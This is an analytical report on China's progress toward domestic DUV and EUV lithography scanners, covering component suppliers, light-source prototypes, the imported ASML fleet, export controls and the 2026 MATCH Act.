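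The 2025 prototype is usually compared with ASML's NXT:1950i of 2009. The AI Futures Project instead puts it level with what ASML had in about 2007, and expects a Yuliangsheng production model of 2027 to resemble the 1950i. The 1950i could make chips down to 22 nm with double patterning, which exposes a dense layer twice. ASML's 7 nm-capable NXT:1980Di came six years later. These comparisons rest on the node the Chinese machine is meant for and on unnamed sources, because there are no measurements to compare.

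Reports that the Chinese machine prints "28nm-class features" in one exposure must refer to the 28 nm node, because no immersion scanner can print 28 nm lines in one exposure. The densest wires at that node have a half-pitch of about 45 nm.

Any immersion scanner with a 1.35 aperture can print the coarse patterns that multipatterning combines into a fine one, so the claim that the scanner can reach 7 nm this way is weaker than it sounds. The 1980Di has the same aperture as the 1950i and improved on it mostly in overlay and speed. If a chipmaker wants lines 20 nm wide with 20 nm gaps, it can print every second line in one exposure and the rest in another. An overlay error of 2.5 nm in the second exposure makes the gaps alternate between 17.5 and 22.5 nm. With an error of 8 nm, they alternate between 12 and 28 nm, and many of the chips will fail. The extra exposures also take up scanner time,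 which further reduces the number of wafers a slow machine can finish.

A scanner good enough only for 28 nm could still help with advanced chips. If SMIC trusted it on its 28 nm lines, the company could use more of its ASML machines for 7 nm. The Chinese companies have not released an overlay figure from a fab, which would settle much of this argument.

### The parts inside and around the scanner

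A scanner has many thousands of parts, so "mostly domestic" can mean very different things. For example, a scanner could be 90% Chinese by number of parts and still not work without an imported laser. American Affairs warns that reported localisation percentages depend on the definition used and that nobody can check them against company disclosures.

| Part | Leading suppliers outside China | Chinese developers |
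|---|---|---|
| Laser | Cymer, Gigaphoton, Coherent | RSLaser |
| Projection lens | Zeiss | CIOMP and SIOM, two state research institutes |
| Wafer stage | ASML and Nikon, for their own machines | UPrecision |
| Immersion unit | ASML and Nikon, for their own machines | None named in reports on Aishengna |
| Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | Nata Opto-electronic, Xuzhou B&C |
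| Coater track | Tokyo Electron | Kingsemi |

The laser is one of the two weakest parts in the machine. RSLaser delivered China's first high-power laser of this type in 2018. Its 193 nm prototype fires 4,000 pulses a second and suits scanners for the 90 nm and 65 nm nodes. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026) describes it as generations behind what a 28 nm immersion machine needs. A scanner sweeps a narrow slit of light across each field, and every point under the slit has to receive many pulses to even out the differences between them, so the wafer has to move more slowly when the laser fires fewer pulses a second.

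American Affairs cites reports that the machine being tested at SMIC contains an RSLaser light source, while 배 treats RSLaser's involvement as possible but unconfirmed. If the reports are right, either RSLaser has a much better laser than the known prototype or the scanner is slow. The laser may instead be among the parts from Japan, where the laser maker Gigaphoton is based, but no report has identified those parts.

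The lens is probably even harder to replace. It has to gather light at the 1.35 aperture and keep the image undistorted across the whole field, because distortion that differs between machines becomes an overlay error. Zeiss makes these lenses for ASML in a subsidiary whose revenue rose from €1.2 billion in 2016 to €4.1 billion in 2024. In China, CIOMP in Changchun and SIOM in Shanghai do the underlying research. Skilled institutes can make one excellent lens, but Aishengna needs 20 nearly identical ones in 2027, and no public information shows who would make them.

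China looks stronger in wafer stages, which carry the wafer under the lens. UPrecision, founded by researchers from Tsinghua University, makes a dual stage, which lets the machine measure one wafer while exposing another. Its reported precision is 1 to 2 nm, but the definition of precision varies between reports. UPrecision's role in Aishengna's machine is unconfirmed. Even with a stage that positions to 1 nm, the overlay error would be larger, because the lens, the alignment sensors and the wafer add errors of their own.

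The immersion unit has to keep a bubble-free film of water under the lens while the wafer moves rapidly back and forth beneath it. SMEE had no commercial immersion machine to learn from, and its work on dry scanners gave it no experience of keeping stray drops off a wafer. Long runs in a fab are the best way to find such faults, so the immersion unit may benefit more than any other part from SMIC's tests.

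To print a wafer, a scanner needs photoresist and a separate machine called a coater track. The track applies the resist, bakes it, and develops the pattern after exposure. It has to match the scanner mechanically and thermally, so fabs buy the two together. Tokyo Electron held 89% of the world market for tracks in 2022. Kingsemi, in Shenyang, has tracks for the 28 nm class and is working towards 14 nm, so its tracks are roughly level with the domestic scanner.

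Resist is further behind, with Chinese companies supplying less than 1% of the resist for 193 nm immersion. Xuzhou B&C has immersion resists for 45 nm to 28 nm, and its chairman estimates that mass production of China's core advanced resists is five years away. Nata passed a customer's qualification in 2020 and built a line that can make 50 tonnes a year, but has sold little from it. Chinese scanners could also pass qualification and then sell poorly.

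Resist is China's weakest area by market share, but it isn't delaying the scanner, because Chinese fabs already import resist for their ASML machines and can use it in domestic ones. The laser and the lens are more urgent because Aishengna can't finish a scanner without them. The plan for 2027 is to make four times as many machines as in 2026, when late parts from Chinese suppliers were already slowing production. If Japan restricted the parts it still supplies, making even five machines a year might be difficult.

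### Whether state pressure can speed up learning

Like JP Morgan's analysts, Bank of America doubted the importance of a handful of scanners. It estimated that ASML would lose only about 2.4% of its sales even if China built every machine planned for 2027, according to 박. TrendForce expects China to mass-produce scanners given enough time and money, but thinks making them commercially competitive will be harder.

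American Affairs argues the opposite, citing the record of other Chinese toolmakers. After the US controls of October 2022, memory makers such as YMTC and CXMT lost their American suppliers and had to rely on two Chinese companies, AMEC and Naura, for machines that etch patterns and deposit films. These sales gave both companies production experience that would otherwise have taken years to gain, and they moved from copying foreign tools to improving their own. By the end of 2024, AMEC had more than 5,000 etching chambers in use. Chinese tools rose from about 10% to 35% of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in three years, according to China's semiconductor industry association.

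Since late 2025, the state has also required new fabs to buy about half of their equipment at home. This does not seem to guarantee customers for the new scanners, although Tom's Hardware argues that it does. American Affairs describes the rule as unofficial and probably unwritten, with considerable leeway for advanced nodes. A fab could also meet much or all of the quota with etching, deposition and cleaning machines and keep buying its scanners from ASML. That would fit the same 2025 figures, in which domestic suppliers had more than 40% of the market in etching and deposition but 18% in lithography, mostly in scanners for packaging and older nodes.

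Chinese toolmakers can also gain experience more easily in etching than in lithography. A fab runs many etching chambers side by side, so it can try a Chinese one on a single step and compare the results with those from neighbouring chambers. Thousands of chambers also produce far more data about faults than five scanners do. Each scanner handles the same wafer repeatedly, so a fault can spoil work from many earlier steps. Chipmakers have also been under less pressure to buy Chinese scanners, because they can still import some of ASML's immersion machines, whereas YMTC could not get American etching machines at all.

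That could change if the US Congress passes the MATCH Act, a bill that would push ASML and Nikon to stop selling immersion scanners to China and to stop servicing those already there. All three of Aishengna's reported first customers are on the bill's list of restricted companies. They have reason to help a domestic supplier now in case they lose access to foreign scanners, even though its machines are worse than the ones they can currently buy.

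CXMT may be the most willing of the three to use domestic scanners. The DRAM maker has no EUV machines and expects to reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 40,000 in 2020. DRAM contract prices nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware concludes that CXMT would gain from a domestic scanner even if its overlay and throughput were inferior. DRAM is also an easier product to learn on, because the chips carry spare rows of cells that can replace faulty ones. However, high prices raise the cost of every wafer that an immature scanner ruins. CXMT would therefore gain most by adding domestic machines where it is short of scanners, and would have little reason to replace a working ASML machine.

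## China's own EUV programme

Export controls have kept every EUV machine out of China, so Chinese engineers cannot take one apart and compare it with their own, as they can with imported immersion scanners. A secret laboratory in Shenzhen completed an EUV prototype in early 2025, and several other groups are developing light sources. The prototype generates EUV light, but it had not made a working chip when Reuters revealed it in December 2025.

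### How an EUV machine makes and steers its light

ASML's light source uses tin plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost many of their electrons. A generator fires tiny drops of molten tin through a vacuum chamber. A weak laser pulse flattens each drop, and a much stronger pulse from a carbon dioxide (CO2) laser turns it into plasma, which emits light at many wavelengths with a peak near 13.5 nm. Engineers chose tin because it emits more efficiently at that wavelength than the alternatives, according to 钛媒体's *厚度决定速度*, an upbeat Chinese column from November 2026.

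Even so, a commercial source converts only about 5.5% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light (the conversion efficiency), so the laser has to be very large and powerful. The one TRUMPF builds for ASML weighs more than 17 tonnes. Gigaphoton, a Japanese company that developed a rival source, used a laser of more than 25 kW, as it reported in *High-power LPP-EUV source for semiconductor HVM* (2022).

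The plasma emits light in all directions, so a bowl-shaped collector mirror catches part of it and focuses it through a small opening, called the intermediate focus, into the scanner. ASML quotes its source power at this point because the light that passes through it is the light the scanner can use.

The collector is also the mirror closest to the exploding tin, which gradually coats it. Gigaphoton found that its mirror lost less than 0.15% of its reflectivity per billion pulses at around 125 W. At 50,000 drops a second, a billion pulses takes under six hours, so a mirror losing the full 0.15% per billion pulses would lose about a quarter of its reflectivity in 1,000 hours.

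After the intermediate focus, more mirrors shape the beam and direct it onto the mask, which is a mirror with a pattern on it. The last set of mirrors projects a reduced image of the pattern onto the wafer. Each mirror is coated with alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. A pair of layers is about 7 nm thick, roughly half the wavelength, so the weak reflections from all the pairs add up to a strong one. If the thickness is wrong by a few per cent, the mirror reflects the wrong wavelength.

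### Other ways to make the light

Chinese groups are trying to avoid the giant CO2 laser, which they cannot buy. Lin Nan, who worked in ASML's research division from 2015 to 2021, still uses tin but with a solid-state laser, in which a crystal produces the light. *Made-in-China EUV machine targets AI chip output by 2028* (Pao, 2025) reports that his team at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics (SIOM) reached a conversion efficiency of 3.42%. A Dutch research centre reached 3.2% in a comparable experiment in 2019. Lin's team believes 6% is possible in theory. Chinese industry already makes many solid-state lasers, and using them also avoids patents on CO2 systems.

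zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the Chinese outlet TMTPost, called the result a major breakthrough. It is a good laboratory efficiency, but a scanner needs power. Suppose that a quarter of the plasma's light reaches the intermediate focus, a round figure that allows for light the collector misses or absorbs. A 250 W source then needs 1,000 W of EUV at the plasma. At 5.5% efficiency that takes an 18 kW laser, and at 3.42% it takes 29 kW. Lin's laser delivers up to 0.6 joules per pulse, which is about the right size for a 29 kW laser, but it would have to fire 50,000 times a second. Laboratory lasers of this type typically fire a few dozen times a second or fewer.

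Zhao Yongpeng's team at Harbin Institute of Technology uses a small laser to vaporise tin between electrodes, then heats the vapour into plasma with a high-voltage current, which supplies most of the energy. Chinese media put the output at around 100 W, compared with nearly 600 W for ASML, but don't make clear where it was measured. In *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"*, TechInsights says such discharge sources are simpler and cheaper for inspection tools, but expects them to cost far more for lithography, partly because the fab would have to be larger.

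Discharge sources are hard to scale up because the electrodes sit close to the plasma, where they heat up and wear away. In *激光诱导放电等离子体极紫外光源的研究*, 王, 玄 and colleagues (2024) simulated their own discharge source and found a conversion efficiency of 0.23%, with only 1.69% of the radiation in the useful band. At that efficiency, producing 100 W of EUV would take more than 43 kW of input, nearly all of which would become heat. Harbin's apparatus may do considerably better, but Zhao's team would still have to remove several times as much heat to match ASML. According to TechInsights, one scanner with a discharge source went to imec in 2011. ASML built its later machines around laser-produced plasma.

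The most ambitious alternative replaces the plasma with a particle accelerator. Physicists at Tsinghua University in Beijing are working on steady-state microbunching (SSMB), in which electrons circulate in a ring and a laser gathers them into extremely short bunches. Electrons normally radiate independently, so the power rises in proportion to their number. If the bunch is shorter than the wavelength of the light, they radiate in step and the power rises with the square of their number, so a thousand electrons give a million times the light of one instead of a thousand times. Such a source could be very powerful, and it would avoid the tin that dirties the mirrors in plasma sources.

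To produce 13.5 nm light, the electron bunches can be only a few nanometres long, and the ring has to keep them that short on every turn even though circulating electrons tend to spread out. An experiment on a Berlin storage ring in 2021 showed that a pattern made in the beam by a 1,064 nm laser survived for one turn. This was an encouraging test of the principle, but it is still far from a source that runs for months. One ring could feed several scanners, but a breakdown would stop them all.

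Tsinghua has reportedly received funding for a test site in Xiongan, a new city near Beijing. The American start-up xLight is developing a different accelerator source, a free-electron laser. It raised $40 million and aims to have a working prototype by 2028 (van Gerven, 2025, *XLight secures $40M to develop EUV light source*). The US government later agreed to invest up to $150 million (van Gerven, 2025, *XLight gets federal boost for EUV source*). xLight plans to feed its light into ASML's scanners. Tsinghua has no such scanner, so even if its SSMB source worked well, China would still need the rest of the machine.

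### The Shenzhen prototype

Most public information about the Shenzhen machine comes from the unnamed sources in Reuters' December 2025 report. According to Pao's summary, a team that included former ASML engineers completed the machine in early 2025 and was still testing it at the end of the year. It fills nearly an entire factory floor. The government wants the machine to lead to chip production in 2028, but the sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

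According to Reuters, as cited by the AI Futures Project, the team took some parts from older ASML machines and others from Nikon and Canon equipment. It also bought parts from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, through chains of companies that hid the buyer. About 100 recent graduates take components apart to learn how they work, and earn bonuses for putting them back together. Sources in the Chinese programme said the machine would have been "nearly impossible" without the knowledge of former ASML employees.

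The salvaged ASML parts presumably came mostly from DUV scanners, since China has no EUV machines to strip. Sensors and parts of the wafer stage might be adaptable, though they would have to work in a vacuum. DUV lenses are useless because glass absorbs EUV light. The team must therefore have made its mirrors or obtained them elsewhere, but it is unclear from the reports which. Second-hand parts can be enough for one prototype, but it would be hard to build twenty identical machines from them.

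Huawei coordinates the project, which involves thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes across the country. In March 2025, Chinese media described Huawei testing an EUV machine in Dongguan, next to Shenzhen. They credited the light source to Harbin, the optics to the Changchun institute CIOMP and the integration to SMEE. If this was the same machine, it runs on a discharge source, and raising its power will be difficult. The Financial Times has separately linked SiCarrier to an EUV project called "Mount Everest". The AI Futures Project thinks these may all be parts of one effort, but no outsider has shown how they are connected.

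The Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, attacked Reuters for relying on anonymous sources but did not deny that the laboratory exists. This is weak evidence that it does, since the newspaper could easily have denied it.

On the public evidence, the Shenzhen prototype has passed only the first of the five stages towards production, a working light source. The AI Futures Project compares it with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, mainly because the prototype depends on foreign parts. This comparison may overstate the prototype's progress, since one of ASML's machines had made test chips by 2008. In 2026, the AI Futures Project still described the prototype as far from producing working chips, but based this on the same Reuters report. A printed pattern would be the next real evidence of progress.

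Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* makes an even less favourable comparison. The headline applies it to EUV, but the article attributes it to the UBS analyst François-Xavier Bouvignies as a judgement about China's lithography tools in general. In 2004 ASML had just shipped its first immersion scanner and was two years from shipping an EUV machine.

### Langdao's 15 W light source

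In October 2026, the start-up Langdao Silex displayed an EUV source at an industry fair in Shanghai. The company was founded in 2024 and came out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Its source, like ASML's, fires a laser at tin drops. Staff at the stand said that 90% of the system was domestic and that it could be used for exposure tests, according to 上观新闻's *中国极紫外光源样机国产化率达90%，目前距离量产还需3—5年*. They said mass production of the source, not of a scanner, was three to five years away.

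The performance figures come from Langdao's product page for a source called the FlintNano LPP-OXXO. The page lists a 1,000 W drive laser, more than 15 W of EUV output and more than 100 hours of continuous running. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) cautions that the machine on display may not have been this model. Langdao also does not state where between the plasma and the scanner it measured the 15 W, which matters because most of the light is lost along the way.

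Langdao probably measured the 15 W at the plasma rather than at the intermediate focus. The conversion efficiency is above 2%, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026), so the 1,000 W laser should produce about 20 W of EUV at the plasma. EUV mirrors reflect at most about 70%, so even a collector that caught all 20 W could deliver only 14 W to the intermediate focus, and real collectors deliver much less. The conclusion would be less certain if the efficiency were well above 2%.

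Makers of inspection equipment often quote power this way. FindLight's *EQ-10R-HP Electrodeless Z-Pinch™ EUV Source* advertises an American source for inspection and measurement, rated at 20 W over a half-sphere around the plasma. Langdao's source may therefore be no more powerful than equipment that laboratories elsewhere can already order.

The throughput formula expresses the uncertainty about the measuring point in wafers per hour. The Langdao rows below use a dose of 30 mJ/cm² and the 23 seconds of handling time estimated for ASML's NXE:3400B, and assume that 1% of the light entering the scanner reaches the wafer. The plasma case again assumes that a quarter of the light reaches the scanner.

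| Source | Power entering the scanner | Exposure time per wafer | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langdao, if 15 W is at the intermediate focus | 15 W | 141 seconds | 22 |
| Langdao, if 15 W is at the plasma | about 4 W | about 9 minutes | 6 |
| ASML NXE:3800E | about 600 W | about 3.5 seconds | 230 |

Both Langdao results are optimistic, because they assume that the rest of a Chinese scanner would work as well as ASML's did in 2017. Even in the better case, the scanner would expose about 2,200 wafers in 100 hours, whereas ASML's best machine had exposed more than 3,000 in a single day by early 2023. A 100-hour run is also too short to show much about collector wear, because at Gigaphoton's rate the collector would lose less than 3% of its reflectivity in that time.

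Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names output power and long-term stability as the main engineering challenges. At 2% efficiency, a source that delivered 250 W to a scanner would need a laser of about 50 kW, fifty times as powerful as Langdao's. The domestic share could fall as laser power increases, because a 1 kW laser is much easier to buy in China than a 50 kW one. Langdao is also developing a more powerful source, the FlintMicro-LPP, which has reportedly passed the proof-of-principle stage.

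Gigaphoton's history is useful for judging Langdao's timetable. *104 W EUV Light Source Output Achieved* (2010) announced a world record by a Japanese consortium that included Gigaphoton, and a plan to ship the first source fit for volume production in 2011. Laser Focus World's *EUV light source from Gigaphoton reaches 20 Watt output* (2013) gave the company's average output as 10 W and its maximum as 20 W. The 2010 and 2013 figures probably describe different measurements or running conditions, because Gigaphoton called the lower 2013 output a critical milestone. By 2022 the company had reached almost 300 W in short runs.

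Gigaphoton, an experienced laser company, took about nine years to raise the power of its EUV source from 10 W to a few hundred watts, and the source still didn't get into ASML's scanners. That was partly bad luck, because ASML had bought the rival source maker, Cymer. Mizoguchi (2025) reports that Gigaphoton is now adapting the technology for mask inspection.

### Mirrors, masks and resists

Chinese brokers cited by 钛媒体 estimate that the light source makes up 15 to 20% of a lithography machine's value, less than the optics. A Zeiss subsidiary, 24.9% owned by ASML, makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines and sells them to nobody else. In China, 钛媒体 says the network around CIOMP can supply companies like Langdao with collector mirrors and multilayer coatings. Projection mirrors have to be more precise than collectors, which only gather light, because they form the image. A bump 1 nm high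 on a projection mirror shortens the light's path by 2 nm, which is about a seventh of the EUV wavelength but would be only about 1% of the wavelength in a 193 nm scanner.

Small losses at each reflection also multiply. If ten mirrors and a mask each reflected 65% of the light rather than 70%, less than 1% would reach the wafer instead of about 2%, and the scanner would need more than twice the source power to expose wafers at the same speed. China could therefore have a fairly good source and fairly good mirrors but still have a very slow machine.

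An EUV mask starts as a blank plate with a multilayer coating. A particle trapped under the layers can spoil the reflection and print the same defect in every field on every wafer. Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, make nearly all of the blanks, and a third, Lasertec, leads in machines that inspect masks with EUV light. Inspection needs a small, bright spot rather than hundreds of watts, so a weak source is useful. Langdao lists its source's brightness, which an inspection customer would want to know. Harbin's type of source is mostly used for inspecting masks and testing resists. Both groups could find customers for these uses long before anyone in China has a production scanner, and a Chinese EUV fab would also need the inspection tools.

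EUV resists are further behind. The AI Futures Project says Chinese companies have barely begun researching them. EUV is harder for a resist because each photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a 193 nm photon, so the same dose contains a fourteenth as many. At 30 mJ/cm², about 20 EUV photons land on each square nanometre, and the resist absorbs only some of them. Random variation in where they land can roughen or break a line. A team with a weak source could speed up its machine by using a more sensitive resist and a lower dose, but this would leave even fewer photons to draw each line.

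As with DUV, China can import resist for now, though a production line that depended on Japanese resist would be exposed to Japanese export controls. Existing controls on advanced deposition, etching and measuring tools could also make it harder to test an EUV machine at 5 nm and below.

### Publicity and short cuts

Two Korean engineers doubt that Langdao's announcement was mainly about technology. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, said China may be trying to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to domestic pressure on state-backed projects to show results, and said a prototype can attract more money. Ahn compared Langdao with Esol, a Korean company that makes EUV sources for inspection and has printed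 a pattern with one. He said Korea could also announce that as a breakthrough, but that it has "little significance for commercial chip production".

Their explanation fits Langdao, a young company that needs customers and investors. It fits Shenzhen poorly, because a government that wanted to impress Washington would be unlikely to hide its prototype in a high-security laboratory. A motive for publicity helps explain why a modest 15 W result, measured at an unstated point, became international news, but it doesn't make the figure false.

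China could develop EUV faster than ASML did because it can skip ASML's dead ends. For example, ASML tried liquid xenon in its light source before switching to tin, and a Chinese team can start with tin. The basic design is public, decades of research have been published, and former ASML employees can supply some of what the papers leave out. Money is also less of a constraint than it was for ASML, which says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. The third phase of China's main chip fund has about $48 billion to invest across the whole industry, and lithography is an explicit target. The AI Futures Project adds that AI systems could help with the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine and with simulations that replace some experiments.

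However, ASML was already using tin during the six years between its first production system and the first products made with EUV. Most of that time went into making a known design powerful and reliable enough for a fab. China can copy some of the solutions, such as flattening the tin drop before the main laser pulse, but it will have to find the faults in its own lasers, mirrors and stages by running them.

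Chinese groups that use solid-state lasers, electrical discharges or an electron ring avoid the need for a laser that China cannot buy, but ASML's experience is less useful to them. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that UBS has noticed a surge in Chinese lithography patents but still thinks domestic EUV tools are unlikely within a decade. Patents are a reasonable sign of how much work is under way, but a company can file one before it has exposed a wafer.

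## The imported machines China already has, and the rules on them

SMIC prints China's most advanced chips on imported immersion scanners, nearly all of them from ASML. ASML's engineers still maintain machines in China. A supply-chain executive quoted in Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* said most Chinese production lines use ASML or Nikon machines, "even if those are their older models". In December 2026 the US Congress was close to passing a law that would stop sales of such scanners to China and could stop their maintenance there.

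### How many machines there are

*China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) reports that China has 343 immersion scanners and that 270 of them, all made by ASML, can produce 7 nm chips. ASML would need more than two and a half years to build 343 machines at its 2025 rate. If Aishengna keeps to its reported plan, it will have built about 25 machines by the end of 2027, equal to 7% of the imported fleet.

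The figure of 270 reflects what the machines could do, but most of them are probably used for something other than AI chips. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC need immersion scanners too, and foundries use them for 28 nm chips. China could move some of these machines to AI chips, but it would lose the memory and ordinary chips they print now. The count may be slightly low because it leaves out Nikon's scanners. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC uses Nikon's NSR-S631E as well as ASML scanners on its 7 nm lines.

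Other published counts differ mainly because they measure different things. Fedasiuk and Torres refer to "several hundred" DUV machines, a category that includes dry scanners. Only 131 of the 279 DUV machines ASML sold in 2025 were immersion models, so the choice of category greatly affects the count. A count of machines in China also includes those in foreign-owned fabs, which a count of Chinese companies' machines leaves out.

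The widely repeated figure of 600 ASML DUV machines in China by 2025 was wrong. It was the number ASML hoped to be able to build each year for the whole world, according to the company's correction in Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023). ASML blamed a mistranslation.

China bought many of its imported machines while controls were tightening. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* reports that nearly half of ASML's equipment shipments in the second quarter of 2024 went to China. China's share of ASML's revenue has since fallen to about a fifth.

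### How the controls developed

In 2019 the first Trump administration worked with the Dutch government to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington security policy think tank. AEI notes that the ban has held.

The controls on immersion scanners came four years later, in stages. In early 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict them, but SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, described the deal as verbal and pointed out that nobody had said which older models it would cover. The governments decided that over the next two years.

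| Date | Rule | Machines affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Dutch government withholds export licences for EUV | All EUV scanners |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands requires a licence for immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.5 nm or better | NXT:2000i and later models |
| November 2023 | The United States controls scanners with an overlay of up to 2.4 nm when they are going to fabs that make advanced chips | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
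| September 2024 | The Netherlands requires its own licence for the two older models | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
| December 2024 | The United States extends its rules to more foreign-made chip equipment but exempts the Netherlands and Japan | Little direct effect on ASML |

The rules sort immersion scanners by overlay because resolution would not separate them. The NXT:1980i and the NXT:2000i have the same aperture and print equally fine lines in one exposure. The rules define overlay as the alignment error between layers exposed on the same machine, which is smaller than the error between layers exposed on two different machines. The NXT:2000i's overlay is within the 1.5 nm limit for controlled scanners, and the NXT:1980i's is slightly above it. The Dutch rule of 2023 therefore left ASML free to sell the NXT:1980i, which can make 7 nm chips with multipatterning.

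The later rules narrowed this gap without closing it. In testimony to Congress, Ball (2025) said the Dutch government still allowed exports of the NXT:1980i to certain Chinese firms for older types of chip. The best immersion models have needed a licence since 2023 and the NXT:1980i since 2024, so CNAS goes too far in describing China's access to this generation of equipment as "unchecked". AEI is more accurate in saying that immersion machines remain legal to sell to most Chinese buyers.

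Most of these rules depend on who the buyer is. A company-specific ban blocks sales to a named firm or to a fab that makes advanced chips, so officials have to know where a machine will end up and what the fab will do with it. Senate Democrats argue that buyers use front companies and subsidiaries to get round such bans. A fab can also change its products after the machine arrives, because the scanner that prints 28 nm chips can also print 7 nm ones. A country-wide ban removes the need to judge each buyer, but it also blocks sales to factories that make chips for cars and household appliances and have nothing to do with AI.

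### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would make the ban on immersion scanners country-wide. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, sponsored a companion bill in the Senate.

The original House bill was the harshest version. According to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, it barred sales of immersion scanners and cryogenic etching machines (which cut patterns at very low temperatures) to anyone in China. It also restricted every fab belonging to SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT, YMTC or Huawei. The text published by the U.S. Congress required officials to refuse licences for exports to these fabs and for servicing the machines in them. The Senate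 version gave allied governments 150 days to show progress towards matching controls before the United States imposed its own.

The House bill became milder within weeks, after allies and American technology companies objected. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that the new version kept the country-wide restriction on immersion scanners, while Tom's Hardware notes that it dropped cryogenic etching. The committee text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) also softened the rule on servicing, which would only require a licence, while officials would refuse exports to restricted fabs by default.

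Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a fuller version for the House defence bill in June. It sets out a timetable:

1. Within 90 days of the law taking effect, US agencies identify the equipment and fabs to control. They start negotiating with allied governments immediately.
2. Within 240 days, the agencies either certify that the allies have adopted equivalent controls or list those that have not. The Commerce Secretary can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days.
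3. For any country on the list, the United States applies its own controls to that country's machines. It can lift them later if the country adopts equivalent ones.

The United States can apply the ban to Dutch machines because the amendment covers any foreign product that contains controlled American parts, however few. ASML's scanners contain many, including lasers from its American subsidiary Cymer. The text suggests enforcing the ban by restricting the use of such parts or by removing allies' existing exemptions.

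The June version exempts fabs in China that foreign companies already own, and it expires after five years. It also replaces the list of five companies with a reference to an earlier defence law that covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. Hua Hong's fabs would then face the company-specific rules only if they made advanced chips, though Hua Hong still could not buy an immersion scanner. The servicing rule is ambiguous, because one clause only requires a licence, but another requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard" as exports, which could mean refusing them by default.

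The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, according to *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (Ripon Advance, 2026). In the Senate, the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips were due to join a package of amendments, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Sen. Banks's office, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December to attach all three to the final defence bill.

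Congressional negotiators released the agreed text of the defence bill, which includes the MATCH Act, late on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the bill was to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to both chambers for final votes. Earlier on 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) had quoted Senator Ruben Gallego's view that the act was too broad and might be delayed until the following year. The act's inclusion in the bill makes a delay less likely, but it was not yet law on 9 December.

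Techkoll's account of the final text mentions pressure on allies to stop maintaining tools in Chinese fabs but doesn't make clear how strict the servicing rule is. If the bill passes in mid-December and keeps the June timetable, US controls on ASML would begin around August 2027, or October with the extension. Chinese companies could keep buying until then, subject to Dutch licences. The June amendment requires officials who extend the deadline to report what they are doing to prevent stockpiling.

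### What happens if the servicing stops

The June amendment defines "servicing" to include not only repairs but also installation, calibration, software updates, remote diagnosis, training and advice on adjusting the process. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* treats the servicing clause as critical because it is the part of the act that affects scanners China already owns.

Without ASML's help, a scanner would probably get worse before it stopped working. Parts wear, the optics slowly degrade, and the stages that carry the wafer drift out of adjustment. A fab's own engineers can handle daily checks and simple corrections, but they depend on ASML for deeper calibration and software. Overlay, the alignment between a chip's layers, would probably worsen early. Advanced chips would be affected first, because a machine whose overlay had worsened by a nanometre or two could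 still print 28 nm chips while ruining many 7 nm ones.

Parts that wear out set a firmer limit. The laser in a modern immersion scanner fires about 6,000 pulses a second, or about 47 billion a year if it runs a quarter of the time. The chamber where a gas discharge makes the light lasts for some tens of billions of pulses, so a busy scanner needs a new chamber roughly every year. A fab with no spares would begin to lose machines within months.

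Chinese fabs have had plenty of warning, so they have presumably stored spare parts. They could also dismantle some scanners to keep others running. If they gave up one machine in ten, they would still have more than 300. Dismantling machines would not help, however, with a part that wears out in all of them at about the same rate. Staff at the Shenzhen EUV laboratory already practise this kind of work, so some of the skill exists.

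FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says ending servicing and tightening sales could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete "within a few years". That is plausible for 7 nm production, but no country has ever cut off a fleet this large, and two smaller cases had different outcomes. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory company, was still setting up its factory when American toolmakers withdrew their engineers in 2018, and it stopped production within months. YMTC had a working factory when American engineers left in October 2022, and it kept making chips. SMIC is more like YMTC because its factories are already running. However, YMTC lost support mainly for etching, deposition and measuring tools, and could turn to Chinese suppliers for many of them. No Chinese company has experience maintaining ASML's immersion scanners without ASML.

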